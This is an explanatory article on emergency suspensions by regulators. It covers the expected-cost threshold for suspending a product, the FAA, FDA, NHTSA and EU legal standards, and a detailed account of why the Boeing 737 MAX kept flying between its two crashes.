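# Emergency suspension of aircraft, medicines, vehicles and AI models, and the evidence it requires

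## What is an emergency suspension, and when is it worth ordering?

An emergency suspension is an order that stops the use, sale or testing of a product at once, before a full hearing or a finished investigation. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX, then a new airliner model, crashed into the Java Sea about thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Airlines kept flying the model, and 132 days later, on 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing another 157.

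Three days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited all flights of the type by US airlines and in US territory. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could finish their journey before being grounded. The FAA did not yet know why either aircraft had crashed. It had wreckage and satellite tracking data that showed "some similarities" between the two accidents, and it grounded the fleet "pending further investigation". Anyone who objected had 60 days to petition a court of appeals, but only after the grounding had taken effect.

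A suspension differs from a recall, in which the maker takes back or repairs units it has already sold, often while their owners go on using them. It also differs from a permanent withdrawal, because the regulator may lift it after a week or turn it into a withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare. Of 548 new drugs that US regulators approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 were withdrawn, according to figures collected in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015). About 45, possibly including some of those 16, received the most prominent kind of safety warning only after approval, which is one reason regulators need powers over products they have already approved.

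Companies can also halt use of a product voluntarily. Ethiopian Airlines and several other airlines parked their own MAX jets, as Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* recounts. Boeing recommended a temporary worldwide suspension while maintaining that the aircraft was safe, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Only a regulator's order, which bars all aircraft of the type from flying until stated conditions are met, is an emergency suspension, though people call voluntary halts "groundings" too. A company can end a voluntary halt when it likes, but an airline that defied the FAA's order risked losing its operating certificate.

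Four agencies have made most of the decisions worth comparing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States and oversees their operation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for the US market and supervises their testing in people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union and recommends suspensions, which the European Commission makes binding. No agency has a comparable record with artificial intelligence, though two models made by the company Anthropic were suspended in June 2026.

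### Four intervals

Measuring the same four intervals in each case makes it easier to compare an airliner with a diabetes drug. "First warning to decision" is how long the regulator took to act. "Decision to effect" is how long the order took to stop the product's use. "Effect to return" is how long the product stayed out of use. The fourth interval, in which further harm occurred, runs from the first warning to the last harm the product did before its use actually stopped.

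For the MAX, the time from first warning to decision was 135 days, counted from the first crash. The decision took effect within hours. The time from effect to return was longer than the order lasted. When the FAA lifted the grounding, it said the aircraft could not go straight back into service, because it still had to approve each airline's revised pilot training and parked aircraft needed maintenance. Further harm occurred over 132 days, nearly all of the time the FAA took to decide. With medicines and cars, the period of further harm can outlast the order, because tablets stay in bathroom cabinets and unrepaired cars stay on the road.

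How long a regulator took to act depends on what counts as the first warning. Someone who thinks that one crash reveals little about a design would count from the second crash, on 10 March 2019, and conclude that the FAA took three days. Counting from the first crash, in October 2018, has the benefit of hindsight. Neither choice is neutral, and the same difficulty arises with the first odd result in a drug trial or the first complaint about an ignition switch.

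### The simplest rule

Whoever decides whether to order a suspension may have to do so without knowing whether there is a defect. Weather forecasters worked out the simplest form of this decision long ago, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather prediction, credits it to work by Thompson in 1952. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the rule for someone who has planned an event and has to decide whether to cancel. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and L if it is bad, so if the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss is pL. The organiser should cancel when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

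The same steps work for a product in use. Let p be the probability that the suspected defect is real, h the harm per week that a real defect causes, and c the weekly cost of a suspension in idle aircraft, untreated patients or lost sales. Leaving the product in use costs h with probability p and nothing otherwise, so ph on average. Suspending it costs c either way. The regulator should therefore suspend when

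p × h > c, or equivalently p > c/h.

Suppose a product would cause $500 million of harm a week (h) if it were defective and left in use, and suspending it would cost $50 million a week (c). The threshold is 50/500, or 10%. If the regulator puts the chance of a real defect at 15%, the expected harm from leaving the product in use is $75 million a week. That exceeds the cost of suspending it, so the regulator should suspend. At 5%, the expected harm is only $25 million a week, and the product should stay in use. If c were larger than h, suspension would not be justified even if the defect were certain.

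Harm is seldom spread evenly over time, so h is a weekly average. A defect that would cause a $5 billion accident about once in ten weeks has an h of $500 million, even if nine of those weeks pass without an accident. The rule also assumes that someone has put deaths and lost revenue into the same units, which regulators do not always do openly, and that a suspension prevents all of the harm.

The estimate of p can be imprecise. In a one-off choice, a vague 10% that might really be 2% or 18% counts for as much as a firm 10%, because only the average enters the calculation. People find this hard to accept. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey in which 91 US state judges imagined running a drug company and chose between two drugs that did the same job. The old one had a well-established fatality risk of 1 in 100,000. The new one had a lower expected risk, 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed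 about it. Even so, 57% picked the old drug, mostly because they thought a known risk would expose them to less liability. The c/h rule gives a regulator with the same instinct no reason to ignore a suspicion until someone has put a firm number on it, or to overreact to any risk that experts dispute, though such a regulator might do either.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold is lower when the harm is irreversible. If repairs could later undo half of the damage in the example, the lasting harm would be $250 million a week and the threshold would be 20%. Deaths cannot be undone, so if the damage consists of deaths, the threshold stays at 10%. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, similarly says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

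Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find limits to this idea. They model a regulator that can investigate a product only after it has reached the market. They find that the regulator should have the power to ban without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large, but not when it is moderate. Their model treats a ban as final and concerns products that the maker cannot easily modify. A suspension that the regulator can lift is milder, so the case for allowing it on thin evidence is presumably stronger than their result implies. But a suspension can also cause irreversible harm. If a patient dies for lack of a suspended drug, that death belongs in c.

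A good substitute lowers c. If airlines can lease other aircraft or doctors can prescribe an equally good medicine, the cost of the suspension in the invented example might fall from $50 million a week to $10 million, which would lower the threshold from 10% to 2%. For the only treatment of a serious disease, c might be $300 million, and the regulator would need to think a defect at least 60% likely before suspending the treatment.

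Evidence that is due soon complicates the decision, because stopping and restarting takes extra work, such as the retraining and maintenance that the MAX needed. If suspensions could begin and end without any such burden, a test result due next Friday would not change the threshold, because until Friday the choice would still be between ph and c. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, build their analysis of regulation around a similar problem, in which the regulator learns more once an activity is under way, but by then undoing it is expensive.

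Call the one-off cost K, and suppose that decisive evidence will arrive in T weeks. Suspending now costs K + cT. Waiting costs phT in expected harm, plus K with probability p, since a real defect will force a suspension in the end anyway. Suspending now is cheaper when

p > (K + cT) / (K + hT).

With K at $100 million and the other figures as before, the threshold is 25% if the evidence is one week away and about 12% if it is ten weeks away. Evidence expected soon therefore raises the threshold for acting today, and this effect fades as the wait grows. Without the one-off cost K, the wait has no effect and the threshold is simply c/h.

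Waiting is useful only if the new evidence could change the decision. Jewson and colleagues give the example of an event organiser who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for a better forecast on Friday, when cancelling will cost more. The organiser needs to know Thursday's probability of rain and estimate how much the forecast is likely to change overnight. A regulator who puts p at 60% against a threshold of 10%, and expects next week's tests to shift it by a few points, gains nothing by waiting.

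Investigators can read a flight recorder while the fleet is parked, but a drug's rare side effects may never show up unless people take it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study a regulator who keeps updating a belief that a product is good and withdraws it once that belief falls below a cut-off, which also ends the learning. In a model like this, the regulator should leave the product in use somewhat past the point where its expected harms equal its expected benefits, because withdrawing it removes the chance of discovering that it was safe all along. Suspension therefore requires stronger evidence of harm when the evidence comes only from use. How much stronger depends on how fast users would reveal the truth and how much harm they would suffer in the meantime.

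### Two errors and uneven blame

A regulator can err by suspending a safe product or by leaving a dangerous one in use. The labels "Type I" and "Type II" are best avoided for these errors because the literature uses them in opposite ways. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), call approving a bad product a Type I error, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it a Type II error.

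In the invented example, suspending a safe product wastes $50 million a week. Leaving a dangerous one in use costs a net $450 million, the harm minus what the suspension would have cost. The two errors balance at the 10% threshold because a 90% chance of wasting $50 million and a 10% chance of losing $450 million both have an expected cost of $45 million. If a regulator suspends products right at this threshold, nine in ten will turn out to be safe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser similarly remark that an agency that almost never has to withdraw a drug is almost certainly approving too few. By the same logic, an agency whose suspensions always prove justified is probably suspending too late.

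Officials do not bear c or h themselves, but they can be blamed for suspending a safe product or for leaving a dangerous one in use. If they expect more blame for one error than for the other, they will in effect use a different threshold. In the example, an official who counts the harm of leaving a product in use at double its value will suspend at 5%, and one who counts it at half its value will wait for 20%.

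The direction of an agency's bias seems to depend on whether it has already approved the product. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA errs towards caution before approval because people judge a death from an approved drug more harshly than a death for lack of an unapproved one. They once ran a training programme for FDA officials and asked why the officials would not act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The officials usually answered that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

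After approval the incentive can reverse, because suspending a product casts doubt on the decision to approve it. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observed that the FDA office with legal authority over drugs already on sale was the same office that had approved them, and so had the least reason to re-examine them. David Graham, a critic of the agency's handling of drug safety, told the Senate in 2004 that a reviewing division regards a drug it has approved "as its own child". Carpenter admits that the effect is hard to prove, and most of his evidence is testimony of this kind. Figueroa and colleagues predict the opposite bias, even for products on the market, but the regulator in their model has no past approval to defend. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits, which leaves out part of c, and so it bans products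 too readily.

The MAX fits Carpenter's account better, though not conclusively. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and one day before the grounding its head said there was no basis for one, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The FAA says it changed its position because new evidence came in. A year later, a House of Representatives committee criticized the delay, writing that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash, as Good Morning America reported. The committee's final findings, given in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), included "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

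That blame came only after a second crash. Had the FAA grounded the type in November 2018, airlines could have calculated their losses, but nobody would have known which 157 people the grounding had saved. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, write that regulators generally face this problem, because the public sees the harm they fail to prevent and seldom the harm they do prevent. In their experiment with 5,765 people in six countries, a regulator that imposed a high fine instead of a warning gained only 0.14 points of trust on a seven-point scale. The fictional companies in the experiment had clearly been negligent, and a suspension based only on suspicion might well earn less trust.

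Unnecessary suspensions may also make the next one harder to enforce. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add to the forecasters' rule the chance that people ignore a warning. If that chance is fixed, the threshold stays the same, because ignored warnings reduce the cost and the benefit of warning in the same proportion. The threshold changes only if a false alarm today makes people less willing to comply later, and c should then include that loss. This effect is probably small for a grounding, which airlines can hardly ignore, but it matters more for a recall, where owners have to bring their cars in.

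## What must each agency show before it can suspend a product?

Congress and the agencies define the thresholds for suspending a product with phrases such as "unsafe condition" and "imminent hazard" rather than probabilities. Both the wording and the rank of the official who decides vary a good deal between products, and the rank may matter as much as the wording.

### Aircraft

The FAA usually acts through an airworthiness directive, a binding safety rule for a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. *Airworthiness Directives*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the agency to find that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and that it is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A cracked fitting on one jet may meet the first requirement. If a mechanic cracked it by dropping a tool, it doesn't meet the second, because other jets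 of the type probably don't have the fault.

The FAA can issue a directive before anyone is hurt, and neither part of its test mentions cost. An airline that ignores a directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft. However, the airline can propose another fix that is just as acceptable for safety, and the FAA can let it fly the aircraft to a repair base. The text dates from 2002 and was still in force in June 2026.

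An airworthiness directive is a rule, so the FAA normally publishes a proposal and asks for comments before issuing one. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* also describes a final rule that the agency adopts immediately and takes comments on afterwards. An emergency airworthiness directive is faster still because it binds operators as soon as they receive it.

The FAA can also act before it has found an unsafe condition. *Regulations and orders*, 49 USC 46105(c), lets its Administrator issue orders immediately, "with or without notice", if, in the Administrator's opinion, an emergency affecting air safety requires immediate action. The FAA used this power to ground the MAX before it had identified a defect. The original 1958 law allowed only "just and reasonable" orders, but the drafters who reorganised the statute in 1994 cut those words as surplus.

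In an emergency, the FAA Administrator can also act without the Transportation Secretary's prior approval, even to issue a regulation with an annual economic effect of $250 million or more, according to *49 U.S.C. § 106*. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. Airlines can challenge the order in a court of appeals, which can put it on hold for "good cause" under the U.S. Code.

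A third power, in 49 USC 44709, lets the FAA suspend certificates, including type certificates. A type certificate approves a design, and the airworthiness of each aircraft built to that design depends on it. The FAA must decide, after an inspection or other investigation, that safety and the public interest require the suspension. It must also tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer before acting.

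The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal normally puts the suspension on hold, but not if the FAA declares an emergency. In that case, the holder has ten days to file an appeal, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days of that request and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing.

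Congress added the five-day review in 2000. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* recounts that 24 pilots sought it in the first six months and none managed to put an emergency order on hold, because the judges had to accept all the FAA's allegations as true. Those cases concerned pilots' certificates. A manufacturer with test data might have had a better case, but the data would have been of little use because the judges couldn't consider factual challenges.

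### Medicines

The FDA has the most power over a drug that it hasn't yet approved. A company that wants to test one in people must apply to the agency and wait 30 days, after which the trial can begin unless the FDA objects. The FDA can stop the trial at any time with a clinical hold. Under the rules in the eCFR, it can stop an early trial if the subjects face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", but also if the application contains too little information to assess the risk, so it doesn't always need evidence that the drug is dangerous. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a drug whose impurities the company hasn't described well enough. In later trials, the agency can also object to a design that clearly can't meet the trial's objectives.

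Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the patients. Under *§ 355* of the U.S. Code, the main statute on new drugs, the FDA has to consider the disease being treated and the subjects' health. A risk that would stop a trial of a headache pill might be acceptable in a trial of a drug for terminal cancer.

The director of the division reviewing the drug usually orders a hold, and can do so by telephone. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. Once the hold begins, the company must stop recruiting and normally has to take existing patients off the drug. The FDA must send the company a written explanation within 30 days, and must reply within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its objections. A trial on hold cannot resume without the FDA's permission, even if the FDA misses that deadline, although a new trial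 may begin if the FDA does not respond. If the danger is "immediate and substantial", the head of the FDA's drug or biologics centre must terminate the company's permission to test the drug, and the company gets a hearing afterwards.

The FDA ordinarily has to give a company notice and offer a hearing before withdrawing approval of a drug already on the market. If the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this decision, whereas a division director can stop a drug trial by telephone. The suspension also covers generic copies that rely on the original drug's approval, according to the eCFR.

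A hazard can count as "imminent" before anyone is injured. A section of the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, which dates from 1977 and was still in force in June 2026, requires evidence of a significant threat to health that needs immediate correction and shouldn't continue during a hearing. An official can find such a hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm. The FDA Commissioner, who advises the Secretary, has to consider how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be.

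Doctors and patients who challenged the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug, argued that only a crisis should count as an emergency. Judge Corcoran disagreed in his *Memorandum and Order* and borrowed a test from pesticide law. Under that test, an emergency exists if there is a "substantial likelihood that serious harm" will occur during the time that ordinary proceedings can realistically be expected to take. Slow proceedings therefore make an emergency easier to prove. If a withdrawal takes a year instead of a month, twelve times as much harm may fall within the period that counts.

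Judge Corcoran accepted the Secretary's five criteria, which resemble the c/h rule. The severity of the harm during the proceedings corresponds roughly to h, and its likelihood to p. The risk to patients who lose the drug is part of c. The Secretary also considered whether other measures would protect the public and how likely the FDA was to withdraw the drug in the end. The judge asked only whether the decision had a rational basis, not whether the Secretary had weighed the criteria correctly. He also read "immediately" loosely, allowing the Secretary to phase in the suspension and make exceptions for patients who needed the drug.

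Vaccines, blood products and other biologics come under a separate licensing system with a lower threshold for suspension, so a vaccine is legally easier to suspend than a pill that carries the same risk. According to the FDA's *Enforcement Actions (CBER)*, the agency can suspend a licence immediately when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that grounds for revocation exist and that they create "a danger to health". Revocation normally requires notice and the offer of a hearing, according to the eCFR's *Revocation of license*, but suspension doesn't. Suspension also doesn't require a cabinet member's approval, because in 1999 the FDA's *Delegations of Authority and Organization* gave the power to the director and deputy directors of its biologics centre.

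The FDA has still more freedom with an emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily allows an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the agency can grant an EUA if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. It can revoke the EUA when those conditions no longer hold, or when other circumstances make revocation "appropriate to protect the public health or safety".

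That last ground is very broad. The FDA used the wording of that ground in December 2024 when it revoked the emergency use authorization of bebtelovimab, a Covid-19 antibody, at the maker's request after all stock had expired. Congress also committed decisions on these authorizations to the agency's discretion, which leaves courts little to review. A patient already taking an unapproved product can continue after revocation if the doctor finds it necessary.

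Provisional permission was easy to end even before EUAs existed. In 1976 the FDA ended the provisional approval of Red No. 2, a food colouring, after Soviet studies found that it caused cancer in rodents and the agency's own flawed study couldn't prove it safe. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Certified Color Mfrs. Ass'n v. Mathews* reports that a court upheld the decision because Congress had let the FDA act whenever it judged this "necessary to protect the public health", a broader standard than the pesticide law's hazard test.

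Under Directive 2001/83/EC, European authorities must suspend, revoke or change the authorisation of even a fully approved medicine if they consider it harmful or ineffective, or its risk-benefit balance unfavourable. For a medicine authorised across the European Union, the EMA gives an opinion and the European Commission decides. A member state can suspend use on its own territory in the meantime if the danger is urgent.

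### Vehicles

NHTSA has no general power to suspend a vehicle immediately. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so there is no government approval for the agency to suspend.

Under 49 USC 30118, NHTSA can order a recall if it decides that a vehicle fails a safety standard or has a "defect related to motor vehicle safety". It must first announce an initial decision and let the manufacturer and the public respond. It can order the company to notify owners and provide a remedy only after it makes a final decision. If the company refuses, the government must prove the defect again in court. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal use, meaning more than a trivial number.

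Most vehicle recalls begin when a manufacturer decides in good faith that its vehicles have a safety defect. The manufacturer must then notify NHTSA, and federal law bars dealers from selling new vehicles under the recall until they have been repaired. This ban gives legal force to a "stop-sale order", which is usually the manufacturer's instruction to its dealers to hold those vehicles. The order doesn't prevent owners from driving their cars, and the ban doesn't cover ordinary used-car sales. Since 2016, however, large rental companies have had to keep unrepaired recalled cars off the road.

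Congress has given the Transportation Secretary a much stronger power over trains than over cars. *49 USC 20104* lets the Secretary immediately order whatever restrictions are necessary if an unsafe condition creates an emergency involving "a hazard of death or personal injury". The Obama administration asked for an imminent-hazard power over vehicles in a 2014 transport bill, but Congress didn't grant it. A car company can therefore keep selling a car while it contests a defect finding, whereas an airline can't fly a fleet the FAA has grounded while it contests the grounding.

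### Why the hearing can come later

The US Constitution forbids governments to take property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. Courts generally treat a licence that someone already holds as property. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said was putrid, and the cold storage company wanted a hearing before it gave them up. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food before a hearing, because people might otherwise eat it. If the meat turned out to be sound, the owner could sue for its value.

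*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave courts a more general method. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed the importance of the benefits to him, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government and the public. It held that he didn't need a hearing before his benefits stopped, partly because he could have one later and receive back payments if he won. The same method favours suspending a dangerous product before a hearing, because the public interest is strongest in such cases.

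But a company seldom gets anything like back payments when a regulator wrongly suspends its product. An airline usually can't recover the cost of idle aircraft from the FAA, so the timing of the later hearing matters more to it than it did to Eldridge. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a full hearing but ruled against the state because its law didn't assure him a prompt one afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

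The Court has set no single deadline. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, under a law that required a response within five days to a mine operator's request for temporary relief. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official who was facing criminal charges. The NTSB's five-day and 60-day limits fall within that range. The drug statute provides for an "expedited" hearing but sets no number of days, which leaves more room for dispute.

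### Who has to prove what

Before a drug is approved, the burden of proof is on the company. The Secretary must refuse approval if there is "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe. After approval, most of the burden moves to the agency, which needs a reason beyond insufficient information to withdraw the approval.

The FDA can withdraw approval of a drug without proving that it is dangerous if new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". In *Hess & Clark Division of Rhodia Inc v. Food & Drug Administration*, a 1974 case about a hormone in animal feed, the FDA had withdrawn approval without a hearing, while conceding that it had "no evidence of a public health hazard". The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency must first produce new evidence that puts safety in doubt, and only then must the manufacturer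 show that the drug is safe.

The FDA's burden is lighter when the question is whether a drug works, because it can withdraw a drug for lack of substantial evidence that it does. In a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, the agency had proposed withdrawing products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound sold to treat fragile blood vessels. Expert panels had found no proof that the products worked, and the maker offered no well-controlled trials. The FDA didn't need its own trial showing that they were ineffective.

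Aircraft follow much the same pattern. A manufacturer must show that its design meets the FAA's standards to receive a type certificate, and the FAA must later find an unsafe condition before it can issue a directive. For vehicles, NHTSA bears the burden of proof from the first sale. Emergency powers move some of that burden back to the company, because the agency can act on a judgement that the company must then get overturned while its product is out of use.

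| Power | What the agency must show | Who decides | Hearing first? | Burden | Review | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | Unsafe condition, likely in others of the same design | FAA | No hearing; comments first unless urgent | FAA | Court of appeals | Required work or an approved alternative |
| FAA emergency order | Opinion that an air-safety emergency needs immediate action | FAA Administrator | No | FAA, but only to support its opinion | Court of appeals | FAA changes or lifts the order |
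| Aircraft certificate suspension | Safety and the public interest require it | FAA | Yes, except in an emergency | FAA | NTSB, then court | FAA lifts it or NTSB reverses it |
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge | Usually an FDA division director | No; discussion first unless urgent | Largely the company | Reconsideration within FDA | Complete response, then FDA's permission |
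| Imminent-hazard suspension | Serious harm likely before ordinary proceedings end | Health Secretary in person | No; expedited hearing afterwards | Secretary | Court, deferentially | Secretary reinstates approval |
| Ordinary drug withdrawal | Drug unsafe, or no longer shown to be safe or effective | FDA, for the Secretary | Yes, if there is a real factual dispute | FDA first, then the company | Court of appeals | Approval reinstated if the facts require it |
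| Biologics licence suspension | Reasonable grounds for revocation and a danger to health | FDA biologics centre | No | FDA | Hearing if FDA moves to revoke | Company corrects the problem |
| EUA revocation | Conditions no longer met, or public health favours it | FDA | No | FDA, lightly | Very limited | New authorization |
| EU medicine suspension | Harm, lack of effect or an unfavourable balance | European Commission, on EMA's advice | Company can respond in writing | Authorities | EMA re-examination, then EU courts | Company meets the stated conditions |
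| Vehicle recall order | Safety defect or failure to meet a standard | NHTSA | Yes, a chance to present views | NHTSA | District court, afresh | Repair before sale |

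## Why did the 737 MAX keep flying between its two crashes?

The 737 MAX kept flying after the crash of Lion Air flight 610 because the FAA expected pilots to cope with a fault in the flight controls until Boeing could fix it. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling pilots how to handle the fault. It already knew roughly what had gone wrong on the Lion Air flight. It used a second power, grounding the type, only on 13 March 2019, after the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

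### How one sensor could push the nose down repeatedly

The fault was in software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward, which makes the control column feel lighter than US rules allow when the aircraft nears a stall, a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS makes the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop. Without MCAS, the MAX would not meet the regulations, according to *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020).

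A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The original MCAS relied on only one vane. If that vane gave a falsely high reading while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it tilted the stabilizer again.

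The system could move the stabilizer by the full amount each time, however far it had already moved. After several such movements, pulling back on the column might no longer raise the nose. Two cut-out switches beside the pilots would disable the system, but the crew first had to realise that the stabilizer was the problem.

The fault was hard for pilots to identify. Besides triggering MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading could make the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but it didn't work on more than 80% of MAXs. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing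 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On flight 610, which had a miscalibrated replacement sensor, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

### The November directive

Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared a preliminary analysis with the FAA on 4 November. FAA and Boeing engineers concluded that the stabilizer's movements matched repeated activation of MCAS. The recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which the same fault had occurred. That crew had used the cut-out switches and landed at their planned destination. The FAA concluded from this flight that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could deal with the fault using existing procedures, although the next crew had not managed to.

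The FAA carried out a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November and alerted foreign regulators on 6 November, the same day Boeing sent airlines its own bulletin. In the directive, the agency declared an unsafe condition that could lead to "possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to follow the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a command, and listed the warnings they might see. The FAA regarded this as an interim measure and instructed Boeing to change the software.

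FAA engineers had named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in August 2019, later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the omission left pilots with a poor understanding of the system. She said the symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis, and faulted the FAA for not requiring training.

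Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for more information. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the American Airlines pilots' union, and predicted that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December FAA staff completed a formal risk analysis using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The method combines estimates of how often a fault will occur across a fleet, how often it will cause a crash and how many people will die. The analysts assumed that 4,800 MAXs would fly over a fleet lifetime of 30 years, and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to the fault. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) describes this as 99 crews in 100 reacting successfully within 10 seconds. The analysts also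 assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

The FAA projected that without a software fix, there would be 15.4 MAX crashes and 2,921 deaths, with a crash about every two years. FAA guidelines call for at least an airworthiness directive when the projected number of crashes is above 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The projection for the MAX was 770 times that threshold.

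The result depends heavily on how often crews fail to handle a false sensor reading. A crash requires both the false reading and the crew's failure, so 15.4 crashes at a failure rate of 1% imply about 1,540 false readings over the life of the fleet. If the number of false readings stays the same, a failure rate ten times higher means ten times as many crashes.

However, the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and Dickson said it had done the analysis to help decide how quickly to require that fix, FlightGlobal reported. The risk over the next few months therefore mattered more than the total over 30 years without a fix. The FAA's Seattle office judges the urgency of a repair partly by the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

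A rough estimate of that short-term figure starts from the 15.4 crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which is about one crash a year for every 9,400 aircraft. At that rate, about 400 MAXs flying for the seven months until July 2019 would have a 2.5% chance of at least one crash. The table shows how the figures change with the share of crews that fail.

| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 | Expected deaths before July 2019 |
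|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% | 47 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% | 237 |

The short-term risks could be up to about twice as high if the 4,800 aircraft entered service gradually over the 30 years, because the same number of crashes would occur over fewer years of flying.

The projection of 15 crashes has become the best-known evidence against the FAA, but by itself it doesn't show that the agency should have grounded the fleet in December. Under the FAA's assumptions, the expected toll before the fix arrived was about five deaths, and an official might reasonably have hesitated to ground hundreds of aircraft to prevent that. But the expected toll was 47 if 1 crew in 10 would fail, and if half would, a second crash before July was more likely than not.

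The FAA had little evidence for its assumption that 1 in 100 crews would fail to handle the fault. Of the two crews it knew had faced it, one had crashed. At the assumed rate, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be about 2%. This comparison is biased, because investigators looked at the earlier flight only after the later one had crashed, and other crews might have handled the same fault without anyone noticing. Still, it was a good reason to try higher failure rates in the analysis.

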